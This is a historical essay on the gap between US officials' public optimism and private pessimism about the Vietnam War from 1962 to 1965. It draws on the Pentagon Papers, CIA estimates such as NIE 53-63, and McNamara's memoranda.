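# Private pessimism and public optimism: Vietnam-era officials, the Pentagon Papers, and the comparison with AI developers

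## The war, the officials and the secret study

The Vietnam War was fought between communist North Vietnam, with the insurgents it supported in the South, and anti-communist South Vietnam, which relied on the United States for money, weapons and eventually soldiers. Between 1962 and 1968, American officials often told the public that the war was going well, or at least improving. In internal papers, some of the same officials and many of their analysts judged its prospects to be considerably worse. Historians can compare the public and private assessments largely because of the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American involvement from 1945 to 1968. Daniel Ellsberg, who contributed to the study, leaked it to the press in 1971.

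### From advisers to an army

France lost its colonial war against the communist-led Viet Minh in 1954, a conference at Geneva left Vietnam divided, and the Eisenhower administration backed the new government in the South. For nearly two decades, American officials justified this support with the domino theory, which held that if South Vietnam fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. President John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, sent more military advisers, eventually more than 16,000 according to The History Place, along with helicopter units that carried South Vietnamese troops into battle. In February 1962 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, set up a headquarters in Saigon called Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV) to run the effort. Its enemies were the communist-led insurgents in the South, whom the Americans and South Vietnamese called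 the Viet Cong.

In November 1963 South Vietnamese generals, with American encouragement, overthrew President Ngo Dinh Diem, who died in the coup. Three weeks later an assassin killed Kennedy, and Lyndon B. Johnson inherited the war. After the Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku on 7 February 1965, Johnson authorised Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, according to the U.S. Army's *50 years ago*. Marines landed at Da Nang in March and Army combat units followed. Clemson University's *Selected Statistics on the Vietnam War, With a Few from Iraq* gives year-end totals of 23,300 Americans in Vietnam in 1964, 184,000 in 1965, 385,000 in 1966, 486,000 in 1967 and 537,000 in 1968. The number killed by hostile action rose from 147 in 1964 to 14,592 in 1968. American strength peaked at 543,000 in April 1969, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of April 9*.

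Progress in such a war was hard to see on a map. The historian Edwin Moïse explains in *The War in Numbers* that the capture of a crucial city seldom decides a guerrilla war, so the Americans relied on statistics. Their main military strategy was attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, and the chief evidence that it was working was the "body count" of enemy dead. For pacification, the parallel effort to bring the countryside under government control, officials gave hamlets letter grades. Claims of progress therefore very often rested on numbers, which people inside the government constantly argued about.

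### The people and offices

Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from January 1961 to February 1968, had used statistics to help manage air operations in the Second World War and later ran the Ford Motor Company. He wanted briefings full of figures and remembered them remarkably well. His aide John McNaughton headed International Security Affairs, the Pentagon's political-military branch, and was one of the main planners of the air war against North Vietnam. In May 1967 McNaughton told McNamara in a private note that many Americans thought "the establishment" had gone out of its mind.

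General William Westmoreland took over MACV from General Paul Harkins in June 1964 and commanded it through the build-up. Leslie Gelb, who had worked under McNaughton as a young Pentagon official, described Westmoreland as one of the most optimistic people in the government and thought his optimism was genuine (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *Interview with Leslie H. Gelb*, 1982).

Analysts at the CIA and in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office regularly disagreed with MACV. The CIA's estimators prepared National Intelligence Estimates, the formal joint judgements of the American intelligence agencies, and wrote memoranda of their own. Systems Analysis, a staff in McNamara's department, checked military claims against data. Gelb recalled that every month Systems Analysis and one of the offices where he worked produced a single sheet with the categories of enemy forces across the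 top and the estimates of Westmoreland, the CIA and Systems Analysis down the side. Every senior official in Washington must have known that the figures conflicted. Everyone had to convince Johnson, and the civilians who doubted the war relied on McNamara to do it.

### How the Pentagon Papers came about

McNamara ordered the study on 17 June 1967. By then, according to *McNamara in Crisis*, a scholarly study of his last years in office, he had dropped his earlier restraint and begun to question the administration's strategy. McNaughton first proposed his deputy Morton Halperin as director, but McNamara wanted Halperin for other work, so Gelb got the job. Gelb recalled in the LBJ Presidential Library's *Interview I* (1984) that McNaughton handed him a handwritten list of about a hundred questions. Perhaps sixteen to twenty were historical, such as whether the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi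 Minh could have become an "Asian Tito", a communist independent of Moscow. Most of the others were about the war at that time, including how reliable the body count was. Gelb had six people and three months, and McNamara's only guidance was that the answers should be "encyclopedic and objective".

The team soon found that it could not answer the questions without first writing the history behind them. Officials rotated through the war every couple of years, and the government had no institutional memory of its own decisions. Gelb sent McNamara a memo proposing a set of historical essays, each with a summary, to connect the documents, and McNamara ticked his approval. The two men did not meet about the project until Gelb delivered a copy at the end of the Johnson administration, when McNamara was president of the World Bank. McNamara expressed interest, then told Gelb to take it back.

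The study was meant to take three months. According to Gelb's covering memorandum to the final report of the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) Vietnam Task Force (1969), thirty-six professionals worked on it for an average of four months each, and many left before finishing because their own superiors wanted them back. Half were serving officers, a quarter were civilian federal employees and a quarter were professional scholars, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Pentagon Papers*. Gelb thought that they had done an honest job but said that the Pentagon should have hired some real historians. In an article reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *The "Pentagon Papers" and Related U.S. Press Reports* (1971), the New York Times reporter Hedrick Smith estimated that two-thirds of the group had worked on Vietnam for the government at some time, so some were assessing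 policies they had helped to carry out.

Sheehan, Smith and colleagues, the reporters who first wrote about the study, counted about 3,000 pages of analysis and 4,000 pages of documents. Gelb counted 37 studies and 15 collections of documents in 43 volumes. The outline attached to his memo lists 47 volumes including the index, the figure most people now use. Gelb sent the study to McNamara's successor, Clark Clifford, on 15 January 1969, five days before Richard Nixon became President. Readers outside the government had only incomplete versions until 2011, when the National Archives published the whole report as *Pentagon Papers*, about a third of it for the first time.

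Nobody has established why McNamara wanted the study, and Gelb still did not know in 1984. McNamara told Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, that he had asked only for a collection of documents and knew nothing about any studies. He told others, including the diplomat Averell Harriman, that he had wanted a historical record and that Gelb had produced it just as he wished. Some of Gelb's team suspected that the questions were meant to prepare Johnson for re-election, while others thought McNamara was doing it for his friend Robert Kennedy.

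### What the Papers are good evidence for

The team had full access to the files of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, received material from the CIA and could use some State Department cables and memoranda. It had no access to White House files and was forbidden to interview the principal participants. Gelb warned in the covering memo that this method was bound to produce distortions and that he was sure the studies contained them. Without interviews, the team often could not tell whether a striking document had led to a decision or had no effect.

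These conditions make the Papers strong evidence of what Defense Department officials wrote, to whom and when, especially McNamara and McNaughton, whose files were the authors' main source. The Papers are also unusually convenient for comparing private and public positions, because one part, "Justification of the War", sets two volumes of public statements beside nine volumes of internal documents. But the internal documents end with the Kennedy administration, before the most important years. The CIA's *The 'Pentagon Papers'* (1971), a damage assessment written weeks after the leak, called the missing Johnson volume a glaring omission that could hardly be an accident, since the authors plainly had Johnson-era documents and quoted them elsewhere. To compare private and public positions under Johnson, a reader has to rely on the internal documents that the authors chose to quote in the narrative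 studies.

The same CIA memo dismissed the whole study as partial and axe-grinding. The memo was hostile, and the agency's secrets had just appeared in the newspapers, but it was hardly written to defend the agency's reputation, since by Smith's account the study was generally favorable to the CIA. Gelb himself conceded that his colleagues' prejudices "shine through clearly at times". It is therefore safer to rely more on the dated documents than on the commentary around them.

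The Papers reveal little about the President's own thinking. They contain the papers that the departments sent to Johnson, but rarely a record of what he and his closest advisers said when they met. Smith noted in his article for the Congressional Research Service collection that aides commonly wrote the final recommendation before a major decision to the President's spoken specifications. A memorandum urging a course of action on Johnson may therefore record what he had already told its author he wanted. Rusk hardly appears in the Papers either. He seldom put his views in writing, and Time's *Pentagon Papers* remarked in 1971 that he appeared too seldom to be either hurt or helped.

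Gelb thought critics made too much of the missing White House files. He told the LBJ Presidential Library that Johnson's memoirs cite only two documents of any consequence that his team had lacked. That is a fair answer about documents, but it doesn't account for conversations, and some of the frankest judgements of the war never reached an official file. Gelb said in an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that military officers who supported Westmoreland's position in their memoranda were, over lunch, nearly as gloomy as the civilians. An essay on the history site Bunk cites McNaughton's diary as evidence of McNamara's private impulse in 1966 to bring the troops home. Written records can therefore understate the doubt inside a government as well as reveal it.

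Later recollections do not reliably fill these holes. Gelb recalled in 1984 that McNaughton had given him the assignment in about the fall of 1967, but McNaughton had died in a plane crash that July. Gelb also recalled that the team had done no newspaper research, but his own 1969 memo describes using newspapers, periodicals and books to fill gaps.

### Four cases that look alike

An internal–public gap is a difference between what an organisation's responsible people privately judge likely and what the organisation says publicly at the same time. The "credibility gap", by contrast, was a 1960s phrase for public distrust of the Johnson administration's statements on the war. Either can occur without the other, because the public can distrust an honest government or trust a misleading one.

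At least four different situations can produce what looks, from outside, like the same contradiction.

The plainest case is a **deliberate falsehood**, where the speaker knows the statement is untrue. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later the American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, said superiors would radio after a battle to ask for a body count. When he said he had none, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would give them a figure such as 250 to get rid of them.

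A **true but selective statement** is accurate but leaves out something that would change the listener's conclusion. The published totals of American troops in Vietnam are a mild example. They seem to have been correct, but Moïse notes that they excluded personnel on ships off the coast and at the bases in Thailand, Okinawa and Guam that handled much of the bombing. The omission could mislead someone asking how many Americans were fighting the war, though it hardly matters to someone asking how many soldiers were in Saigon.

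In a **false report sincerely believed**, the speaker is wrong without knowing it. Late in 1967 MACV discovered that it had been undercounting South Vietnamese combat deaths for nearly two years, because the reports it received left out men who reached medical care and then died. The correction raised the 1966 figure from 9,469 to 11,953. No one at MACV had a reason to invent the lower number, which fed American complaints that the South Vietnamese were not doing their share. When a battalion commander made up a body count, a general who later repeated it at a press conference may also have sincerely believed it.

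The hardest case to identify is a hedge between two possible outcomes. An official who thinks the war might be won or lost can put the hopeful possibility in a speech and the fearful one in a memorandum without regarding either as false. The military's argument for more troops in 1966 and 1967 was somewhat similar. Gelb described the officers as saying that more firepower would bring better results, without promising victory by any particular date. A disappointing year did not refute that claim, because they could respond by calling for still more firepower.

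Telling these cases apart requires a pair of statements, one internal and one public, by the same person or office, on the same question, at nearly the same date. If the speakers differ, the pair may show only a disagreement. For example, a gloomy CIA estimate beside a cheerful MACV briefing shows that the two offices counted differently, which the monthly sheet already recorded. If the questions differ, both statements may be true. After the communists' Tet Offensive of early 1968, Pentagon civilians concluded that the United States had made very little headway against North Vietnam's main-force units by anyone's figures, but considerable headway against the Viet Cong by MACV's figures. An officer could honestly report the second and still doubt that the war was being won.

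The dates of officials' statements matter because people change their minds, sometimes quickly. In October 1963 McNamara was furious that the State Department had used his own kind of statistics to argue in a memorandum that the war was going badly. By December he was admitting that it was. Comparing that admission with a public statement from early October would make a change of mind look like a lie.

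A matched pair of public and internal statements shows that there was a gap, but which of the four cases it was depends on what the speaker had read and believed that day. The internal statement also needs careful reading. One of the Pentagon historians, commenting on a paper meant for fairly wide circulation in the bureaucracy, warned that the reasons given in such papers do not reliably show why officials made their recommendations. He contrasted them with memoranda that only those closest to the decision would see, which are the best evidence of private judgement.

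## 1962–1963: optimistic field reports and a rewritten estimate

On a visit to Vietnam in May 1962, McNamara told the reporter Neil Sheehan that "every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war". He was similarly optimistic in private. At a conference in Honolulu that July, he acknowledged "tremendous progress" over the previous six months and asked General Harkins, the American commander in Vietnam, how long it would take to eliminate the Viet Cong as a significant force. Harkins estimated about a year after South Vietnam's forces became fully operational. McNamara chose to assume three years and told the military to plan on ending most of the American role by late 1965. *Phased Withdrawal of U.S. Forces in Vietnam, 1962-64*, one of the narrative studies in the Pentagon Papers, describes the resulting plan, which would have cut American personnel from 12,200 in the 1965 fiscal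 year to 1,500 three years later.

McNamara told a reporter much the same thing he told his own commanders, so on this evidence he believed his remark, though it was false. He had some reason to believe it, since new weapons and American-piloted helicopters had brought the South Vietnamese army real gains in 1962. But in June, between the interview and the Honolulu conference, CIA director John McCone returned from his first trip to Vietnam and told McNamara that he was not optimistic and that the American programme was "merely chipping away at the toe of the glacier from the North". McNamara evidently gave more weight to MACV's figures.

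### From a district to Washington

Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* gives the fullest account of what was wrong with those figures. Ford was hardly neutral. In 1962 he headed the Far East staff of the Office of National Estimates, the part of the CIA that drafted National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), and he wrote his history for the agency decades later. He describes what happened to reports at each stage, though he does not follow a single report from start to finish.

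District reports usually began with information from South Vietnamese officials, many of whom invented intelligence or made events sound better than they were. Few Americans knew enough about the country to notice. When McCone visited Saigon in December 1963, he told the ambassador that there was "no excuse for the kind of reporting" Washington had received on Long An Province.

American advisers in the field often saw the South Vietnamese army's problems for themselves. But their superiors were responsible for making the programmes work, and a commander who reported that South Vietnamese troops were performing badly risked implying that he had trained them badly. Superiors overrode negative facts and judgements, urged dissenting junior officers to "get on the team", and sometimes froze them out or moved them elsewhere.

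When the reports reached MACV headquarters or the embassy, senior officers in many cases routed them through MACV's operations staff or the ambassador's front office, rather than letting the intelligence staff or the embassy's political officers send them directly to the intelligence agencies in Washington. As a result, the people running the war edited the assessments of how it was going. The Office of National Estimates complained in February 1963 that field reports played down difficulties and often introduced information from the government's critics with comments disparaging the source. Summaries of long studies showed "an optimism not supported by the details" in the text.

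At that point a patient reader in Washington could still check the summary against the details. Then McNamara ordered MACV to send only finished intelligence reports. In May 1963 several working-level intelligence officers at the Pentagon told the Office of National Estimates that MACV's judgements "are becoming unassailable" because nobody in Washington could see the raw facts behind them. According to George Allen, who worked at the Defense Intelligence Agency at the time, the agency told its analysts to publish MACV's reports without adding interpretation.

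Officials at different levels could therefore pass on the same report with different degrees of honesty. A district official might invent a figure. A staff officer might put a true but selectively encouraging summary on top of accurate, discouraging details. A cabinet secretary who read only the summary could then repeat it in good faith.

Ford judged that reporters in Saigon did better than successive ambassadors and MACV commanders because they listened to the frustrated junior officers. Officials tried to limit what reporters saw. In early 1962 Carl Rowan, a senior State Department official for public affairs, instructed the mission in Saigon not to take newsmen on military operations "likely to result in undesirable stories". The instruction made it policy to select what reporters saw, although an official could follow it and still believe that the war was going well.

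### Ap Bac

In early January 1963 the South Vietnamese army fought its first pitched battle with the Viet Cong, near the village of Ap Bac in the Mekong Delta, south-west of Saigon. It had American helicopters and between four and ten times as many troops, depending on the estimate. It failed to destroy the Viet Cong force, and the Americans lost five helicopters and had nine more damaged.

Lieutenant Colonel John Paul Vann, an American adviser, told reporters shortly afterwards that the battle had been "a damn shame". Harkins told them that he had the enemy "in a trap" and would spring it within half an hour. The contrast is famous, but it does not show a gap between internal and public assessments, because the two statements came from different men.

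Harkins's internal statements match his public ones. In March, in secret comments to the CIA's estimators, he described "steady and notable progress" and an aggressive South Vietnamese attitude that was "becoming more apparent". His command's review of its first year forecast that the military phase of the war could be virtually won in 1963 if the Viet Cong did not receive greatly increased supplies and reinforcements from outside. As late as July, according to his superior, Admiral Harry Felt, the commander of American forces in the Pacific, Harkins was talking about a "white Christmas", meaning that the government would control the whole country by then. He probably believed it, but the evidence is not conclusive, because a commander may not share private doubts with the people who judge his command.

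Washington told the public little about the defeat. In his State of the Union address on 14 January, Kennedy said that "the spearpoint of aggression has been blunted in South Vietnam". At the end of the month Felt predicted victory within three years. A senior team from the Joint Chiefs examined the situation soon after Ap Bac and reported that "the principal ingredients for eventual success have been assembled", which matched the field command's own view. Given reports like these, there is no good reason to treat the optimistic speeches of early 1963 as lies. Most of the officials who doubted this optimism ranked several levels below the speakers.

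### The rewriting of NIE 53-63

Ford noted in *Unpopular Pessimism* (2024) that some officers in the CIA's operational offices enthusiastically shared the White House's view, while others were remarkably caustic. The agency's Office of National Estimates was generally sceptical. According to Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big*, it began a new estimate in the autumn of 1962 because its officers feared that Diem's government was in decline behind a fairly rosy exterior. The estimate, NIE 53-63, took about six months and went through at least three versions.

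The staff wrote the first draft of the estimate. Willard Matthias, who was in charge of the estimate, sat on the Board of National Estimates, the panel of senior officers that reviewed the staff's work. According to his account, *How Three Estimates Went Wrong*, published in the CIA's classified journal in 1968, the staff concluded that nobody could say which way the war was going, that the struggle "at best will be protracted and costly", and that the South Vietnamese alone could not "prevent their own eventual destruction".

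The Board then softened this draft before McCone had seen it. It cut the passage about a long and costly struggle and put more of the blame on Diem's methods of government. Matthias later considered this a serious mistake because it shifted attention from the inherent difficulty of the war to the faults of one regime. The CIA's *NIE 53-63* (1963), a set of draft conclusions dated 14 February and released in 2024, supports Matthias's account of the wording. Ford's history attributes the phrase "protracted and costly" to the 25 February version sent to McCone, but Ford seems to have quoted the earlier staff draft. The text that McCone rejected was therefore milder than Ford's quotation suggests, though still sober.

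The military representatives who reviewed the February draft accepted it. Some had served in Vietnam and been appalled by the South Vietnamese army's performance. The State Department's representative, who thought the draft too pessimistic, made the only formal objection. Matthias believed the draft's criticism of Diem was awkward for a department committed to working with him. Ray Cline, who headed the CIA's analysts, also thought the draft much too gloomy, as Ford (1990) recorded in *Conversation with Willard Matthias*.

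McCone took up the draft on 27 February at the United States Intelligence Board, where the heads of the intelligence agencies approved estimates. In front of a crowded room, he criticised Sherman Kent, the director of the Office of National Estimates, because the draft's judgements differed so widely from those of "the people who know Vietnam best". He named several, almost all senior policy advisers, and told Kent to take their views into account in a new version.

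Kent's officers consulted Harkins, Felt, the ambassador in Saigon, the Army's Chief of Staff General Earle Wheeler, and Major General Victor Krulak, the Pentagon's chief counterinsurgency officer, along with officials from the State Department and the White House. According to Ford, they all criticised the draft, and they objected most strongly to its account of the South Vietnamese army's abuse of peasants. Krulak answered that in East Asia one had to expect that "the soldier will kick the peasant as he goes by". Felt said that such charges came from Radio Hanoi. Wheeler said that he "had received no such reports; neither had General Harkins".

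Wheeler may well have been telling the truth, but the filtering of reports made his answer weak evidence. George Carver, a CIA officer who had drafted much of the estimate, reported on 7 March that practically every returning field-grade officer (a major or colonel) whom the military analysts interviewed shared the draft's judgement of the army's conduct. He added that such observations were "seldom reflected in official correspondence from MACV". Senior officials were treating the absence of these observations from official reports as evidence against analysts who had interviewed the officers themselves.

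Chester Cooper, whom McCone had sent to Saigon, also found the draft too gloomy and thought the government could probably defeat the Viet Cong militarily within about three years. He later changed his mind completely. Matthias remembered the consultations less dramatically than Ford did. He described four meetings in which the officials disputed particular sentences and seemed reluctant to either attack or endorse the paper's main judgements. He thought that none of them was trying to mislead, but that each was too committed to existing policy to view it with detachment.

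The final text, the CIA's *Prospects in South Vietnam* (1963), appeared on 17 April. The table compares its wording with that of the February draft.

| Subject | Draft of 14 February | Final text of 17 April |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the war | No "adequate basis" for saying which way the tide was running | Communist progress "has been blunted" and the situation "is improving" |
| Military prospects | With American help, a "good chance of at least containing" the communists | The Viet Cong "can be contained militarily", barring a great increase in outside support |
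| South Vietnamese commanders | A lack of firm leadership "at all levels of command" | A shortage of experienced leaders, "especially" among junior and noncommissioned officers |
| Politics | Without radical changes, "little hope" of substantially reducing American involvement | "Some promise" of resolving political weaknesses, but doubtful capacity for lasting stability |

The military forecast changed less than one might expect, since the February draft already gave South Vietnam a good chance of containing the insurgents. The largest changes were the new opening sentence and the removal of the warning that the Americans might be unable to leave. The final text kept several hedges, including statements in its conclusions that the situation "remains fragile" and that "no quick and easy end to the war is in sight". When Ford and Matthias discussed the estimate in 1990, they still disagreed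 about how much it had changed. Both had a stake in the answer, since Matthias was defending his decision and Ford had opposed the rewriting at the time. But McCone's reading of the estimate supports Ford's view, because in September he told Kennedy that it had "indicated we could win".

McCone's part in this is odd, given what he had told McNamara the previous June. Ford thought Cuba was almost certainly the main reason for it. In September 1962 the Board had judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles there, and the White House had since been criticising McCone for the mistake. He had probably lost some confidence in his estimators, and they were now asking him to contradict the President's leading advisers. He was also a close friend and frequent golf partner of Krulak, and a close friend of former President Eisenhower, who believed the war was making progress.

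Matthias was candid about his reasons for revising the first draft. He had begun to think it was too gloomy, he had a new deadline to meet, and he feared that the Intelligence Board would impose something worse if he refused to change it. The final estimate was therefore partly a sincere misjudgement and partly a hedge, and Matthias may not have been able to separate the two. Ford and Carver objected and lost. Later writers called this kind of pressure politicisation, and the agency faced it again in the 1967 dispute over enemy numbers.

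The final estimate removed the evidence of a gap between the agencies' private judgement and the President's public claims, though it did not deceive the public, because it was secret. In February the agencies' joint draft was at odds with the President's speech, but by April their formal judgement agreed with him, even down to the word "blunted". A historian who compared only the final estimate with that spring's public statements would find no contradiction.

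The Pentagon historians concluded in *Phased Withdrawal of U.S. Forces in Vietnam, 1962-64* that the people responsible for evaluating the war "were not only wrong, but more importantly, they were influential". Ford applies this sentence to the estimators in his history, but the original covers everyone who reported on and assessed the war, including MACV. The historians softened this criticism by adding that "honest and trained men" had reported what they believed to be true. The influence of NIE 53-63 on its own is less clear, since it mostly confirmed what senior officials already thought. Matthias also recalled one official who wished that policymakers had paid more attention to its cautions.

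The estimate was soon out of date. On 8 May government forces in the city of Hue fired on Buddhist worshippers, and open opposition to Diem spread quickly. The Board assured McCone on 6 June that the unrest did not invalidate its judgements, but in July it revised them and put the chances of a coup or an assassination attempt against Diem at better than even. McCone eventually apologised to Kent, telling him, "You guys had it right the first time," although in September 1963 he had issued a review in which the agency claimed to have "consistently warned of the deteriorating situation".

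### The October 1963 announcement

By September Kennedy was receiving contradictory accounts of the war. On the 10th Krulak, just back from Vietnam, told him that it was going ahead "at an impressive pace". Joseph Mendenhall, a diplomat who had made the same trip, was far more pessimistic. "You two did visit the same country, didn't you?" Kennedy asked. He then sent McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to see for themselves.

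McNamara and Taylor's report of 2 October described the political situation as "deeply serious" but found that the military campaign had made "great progress". They recommended finishing the campaign in the north and centre of the country by the end of 1964 and in the Mekong Delta by the end of 1965. They expected the South Vietnamese to be able to take over from most of the Americans by then, and proposed bringing home 1,000 men by the end of 1963. That evening the White House announced their judgement that "the major part" of the American military task could be completed by the end of 1965. It added that American help would continue until the insurgency was suppressed or the South Vietnamese could suppress it themselves. Newspapers paid more attention to the date, and the New York Times headline was "Vietnam Victory by the End of '65 Envisaged by U.S."

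The most straightforward reading is that officials expected to succeed. The Pentagon historians thought that planning for the withdrawal had begun in "euphoria and optimism" in July 1962, and they recorded that favourable briefings during the October trip led McNamara to speed it up. They thought the plan was also a way of resisting requests for more men and money. Noam Chomsky, the linguist and critic of the war, argued that the internal record before Kennedy's death contained no hint of withdrawal without victory. McNamara's later behaviour also fits this reading. In December 1963 he wrote to Johnson that conditions in the countryside had been deteriorating since July "to a far greater extent than we realized", and he blamed distorted Vietnamese reporting.

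Aurélie Basha i Novosejt disagrees in *The Fall of 1963*, a chapter of her book on McNamara. She argues that he was privately not optimistic, although he did not think the war hopeless either, and that he wanted American forces out whether or not it was won. Her best evidence is a recording of the White House discussions. When Kennedy asked whether the plan assumed that the war was going well, McNamara said he believed the military campaign would be complete by the end of 1965, and that if it was not, the South Vietnamese could still be trained to take over. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked what the point of that was. McNamara replied that the United States needed "a way to get out of Vietnam" and that the plan provided one. He admitted that he was "not entirely sure" of the date for ending the campaign, but he was sure that most of the troops could leave on schedule.

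McNamara's notes from the trip also contain more doubt than the report does. He wrote that the fortified "strategic hamlets" in the Delta were not working as well as officials claimed, and he called one programme "miserably planned". American advisers told him of "little or no progress in winning over the people". When Taylor cited Harkins at the White House, McNamara answered, "He's not a strong officer." Basha i Novosejt thinks McNamara displayed optimism deliberately, a tactic that Robert Thompson, the British counterinsurgency adviser, had urged. On the first day of the trip McNamara noted that "people want to be on winning side" and that word of American doubts would weaken the villagers' will to resist. The announcement would also help him answer sceptical senators at a hearing the following week and commit a divided administration to his timetable.

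The economist James Galbraith went further in Boston Review (2003), arguing that Kennedy had formally decided to withdraw whether or not the war was being won. He cited a memorandum of 4 October in which Taylor told the other chiefs that "all planning" would aim at removing all the special American units by the end of 1965. But the same memorandum ordered quarterly checks on progress, which leaves some doubt about whether the decision was unconditional. Kennedy sounded less committed on the recording. "Let's say it anyway," he said of the 1965 date, adding that they could set a new one if it did not work out.

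The recording and the notes are better evidence of McNamara's private opinion than anything he wrote for circulation, and they make it hard to believe that he simply trusted Harkins. They do not show that he thought the war was being lost. He still assumed that the campaign would succeed on time, and the notes record progress in the Delta over the past year as well as failures. McNamara's anger later that October at the State Department's gloomy memorandum does not fit easily with Basha i Novosejt's reading. If he already doubted MACV's reports, the memorandum should not have surprised him, though he may have been angry because it threatened a plan that depended on confidence. On 8 November Rusk sent him something close to an apology and promised to coordinate future military appraisals with the Defense Department. Most likely, McNamara distrusted the reports, wanted to leave Vietnam, and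 still underestimated how badly the war was going.

If officials expected success, the announcement was false but sincere. If Basha i Novosejt is right, it was a hedge that McNamara and Kennedy published as a forecast because a confident date was useful. The announcement also left out McNamara's uncertainty about the date. Calling it a deliberate falsehood would require evidence that he thought the date impossible, and neither the recording nor the notes provide it.

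The 1,000-man withdrawal is a clearer case of selection. On 30 August an office in McNamara's department warned him that many of the units due to leave were ad hoc groupings of expendable support personnel, and that the public would react badly to a "phony" withdrawal. McNamara told the Joint Chiefs not to create special units for the withdrawal. About 1,000 men left in December, but the Pentagon historians called it "essentially an accounting exercise". American strength had been 16,732 in October and did not fall by 1,000.

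## December 1963 to 1965: escalation despite private doubts

In December 1963, a month after Johnson took office, McNamara gave the first clear example of public optimism alongside private doubt. He spent the 19th and 20th in Vietnam and, after talks with the generals who had overthrown Diem, declared, "I am optimistic over progress to be made during the coming year." Realtime1960s' *McNamara "Optimistic Over Progress To Be Made" in Vietnam*, a day-by-day retelling of the decade's news, reports the remark. On the 21st McNamara wrote to Johnson that the situation was "very disturbing" and that, unless trends changed within two or three months, they would lead "to neutralization at best and more likely to a Communist-controlled state". Neutralization meant a settlement that tied South Vietnam to neither side, which American officials expected the communists to exploit.

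Baumann's *Excerpt from the Pentagon Papers (1963–1964)* reprints McNamara's whole memorandum. McNamara called the new government "indecisive and drifting" and complained that the ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, had "virtually no official contact with Harkins". He reported that the Viet Cong were collecting taxes at will in key provinces around Saigon. He wanted enough additional American staff in the country to produce "a reliable, independent U.S. appraisal" of the war, but otherwise thought American personnel "cannot usefully be substantially increased".

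After briefing Johnson, McNamara told the press, "We are determined that the fight against Communist guerrillas there will be successful." He was stating an intention, which he could do honestly whatever outcome he expected. According to Rubenstein's *McNamara Returns from Vietnam, Reports to President Johnson*, officials also disclosed that day that the Viet Cong had overrun "a substantial number" of strategic hamlets, and administration sources admitted that they had abandoned the 1965 date for withdrawing most of the troops. A careful newspaper reader would have known that the war was going badly, but not that the Secretary of Defense thought South Vietnam might be lost.

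His remark in Saigon is harder to defend. He did hedge in the memorandum, writing that his appraisal "may be overly pessimistic" and that Lodge, Harkins and the junta's leader expected significant improvement in January. But he still thought a communist takeover was the likelier result of current trends, so he was not optimistic about the coming year in any ordinary sense. He was probably trying to encourage the junta, just as in October he had been anxious to keep word of American doubts from reaching the villages.

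Others in Washington were also pessimistic. On 2 December J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told Johnson by telephone that the general situation was "against us as far as a real victory is concerned", according to the transcript in Villanova University's *December 2, 1963* (1963). Later that month Rusk wrote to the President about "public uneasiness and confusion" and asked for an authoritative statement of war aims and of plans for withdrawal, according to a source note in the State Department's *The Johnson Presidency, November 22–December 31, 1963*.

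### The road to Rolling Thunder

The Joint Chiefs instead took the bad news as a reason to escalate. On 22 January 1964 Taylor, their chairman, urged McNamara to set aside the government's "self-imposed restrictions" and prepare to bomb North Vietnam and, if necessary, commit American forces. He thought it unrealistic to expect the complete suppression of the insurgency in one or even two years, and pointed out that the British had needed about ten in Malaya. Sheehan and colleagues found that planning for open war began that spring, a full year before the administration publicly revealed how deeply it was involved and how much it feared defeat.

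Johnson campaigned that autumn as the candidate of restraint. At Akron, Ohio, on 21 October he told voters that he would not send American boys nine or ten thousand miles from home to do what Asian boys ought to be doing for themselves. Three weeks earlier the intelligence agencies had forecast that South Vietnam's politics would keep decaying and that its war effort would peter out. The case for calling Johnson's promise a deception is weaker than it looks in hindsight. The chronology in the Pentagon Papers' *Marine Combat Units Go to DaNang, March 1965* shows officials discussing ground troops in late 1964 only to guard bases, deter North Vietnam or China, or support diplomacy. But on 1 December, four weeks after winning the election, Johnson approved a plan for progressively heavier air strikes on the North, to begin after about a month if the Saigon government made some progress.

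In January 1965 McNamara and McGeorge Bundy told President Johnson that defeat was inevitable unless the United States either used its military power decisively or put everything into negotiation. On 7 February, the day of the attack on Pleiku, Bundy recommended "a policy of sustained reprisal" from the air as the best available way of improving the chance of success. *Vietnam & Cold War*, a historian's collection of course documents, gives the opening of Bundy's memorandum. He put the odds of success between 25 and 75 per cent and argued that the bombing would be worthwhile even if it failed, since nobody could then say that the United States had not done all it could. The intelligence agencies had already judged that such measures would not make Hanoi give up the insurgency.

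Rolling Thunder needed the air base at Da Nang, and Westmoreland asked for Marines to guard it. Taylor, by now ambassador in Saigon, objected in a cable of 22 February. He argued that the deployment would reverse a long-standing policy and invite requests for more troops. He also argued that a "white-faced" soldier could not tell friendly Vietnamese from unfriendly ones, and that the Americans would fail to adapt to guerrilla war, as the French had. He still supported landing one battalion, because Westmoreland was so worried about the base. Two battalions landed on 8 March.

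The Defense Department announced the landing, and Rusk explained on national radio and television that the Marines' mission was to help protect the base. The Pentagon historians concluded that nearly everyone in Washington saw the landing as a one-time response to a particular danger. The public account matched the private one on that point but left out how officials saw the war itself. The historians wrote that officials' estimates in early 1965 were "universally gloomy", and that the most hopeful predicted a Viet Cong takeover in a year.

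### McNaughton's percentages

On 24 March McNaughton sent McNamara the first draft of a plan for South Vietnam. Hostos Community College's *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965) reproduces the draft and its annex, which opens with a list of American aims. McNaughton gave a weight of 70 per cent to avoiding "a humiliating US defeat (to our reputation as a guarantor)", 20 per cent to keeping South Vietnam and neighbouring territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent to letting the South Vietnamese "enjoy a better, freer way of life". He also wanted the United States to come out of the crisis without "unacceptable taint" from its methods, but gave this aim no percentage. He noted that helping a friend was not an aim, though it would be hard to stay if the South Vietnamese asked the Americans to leave.

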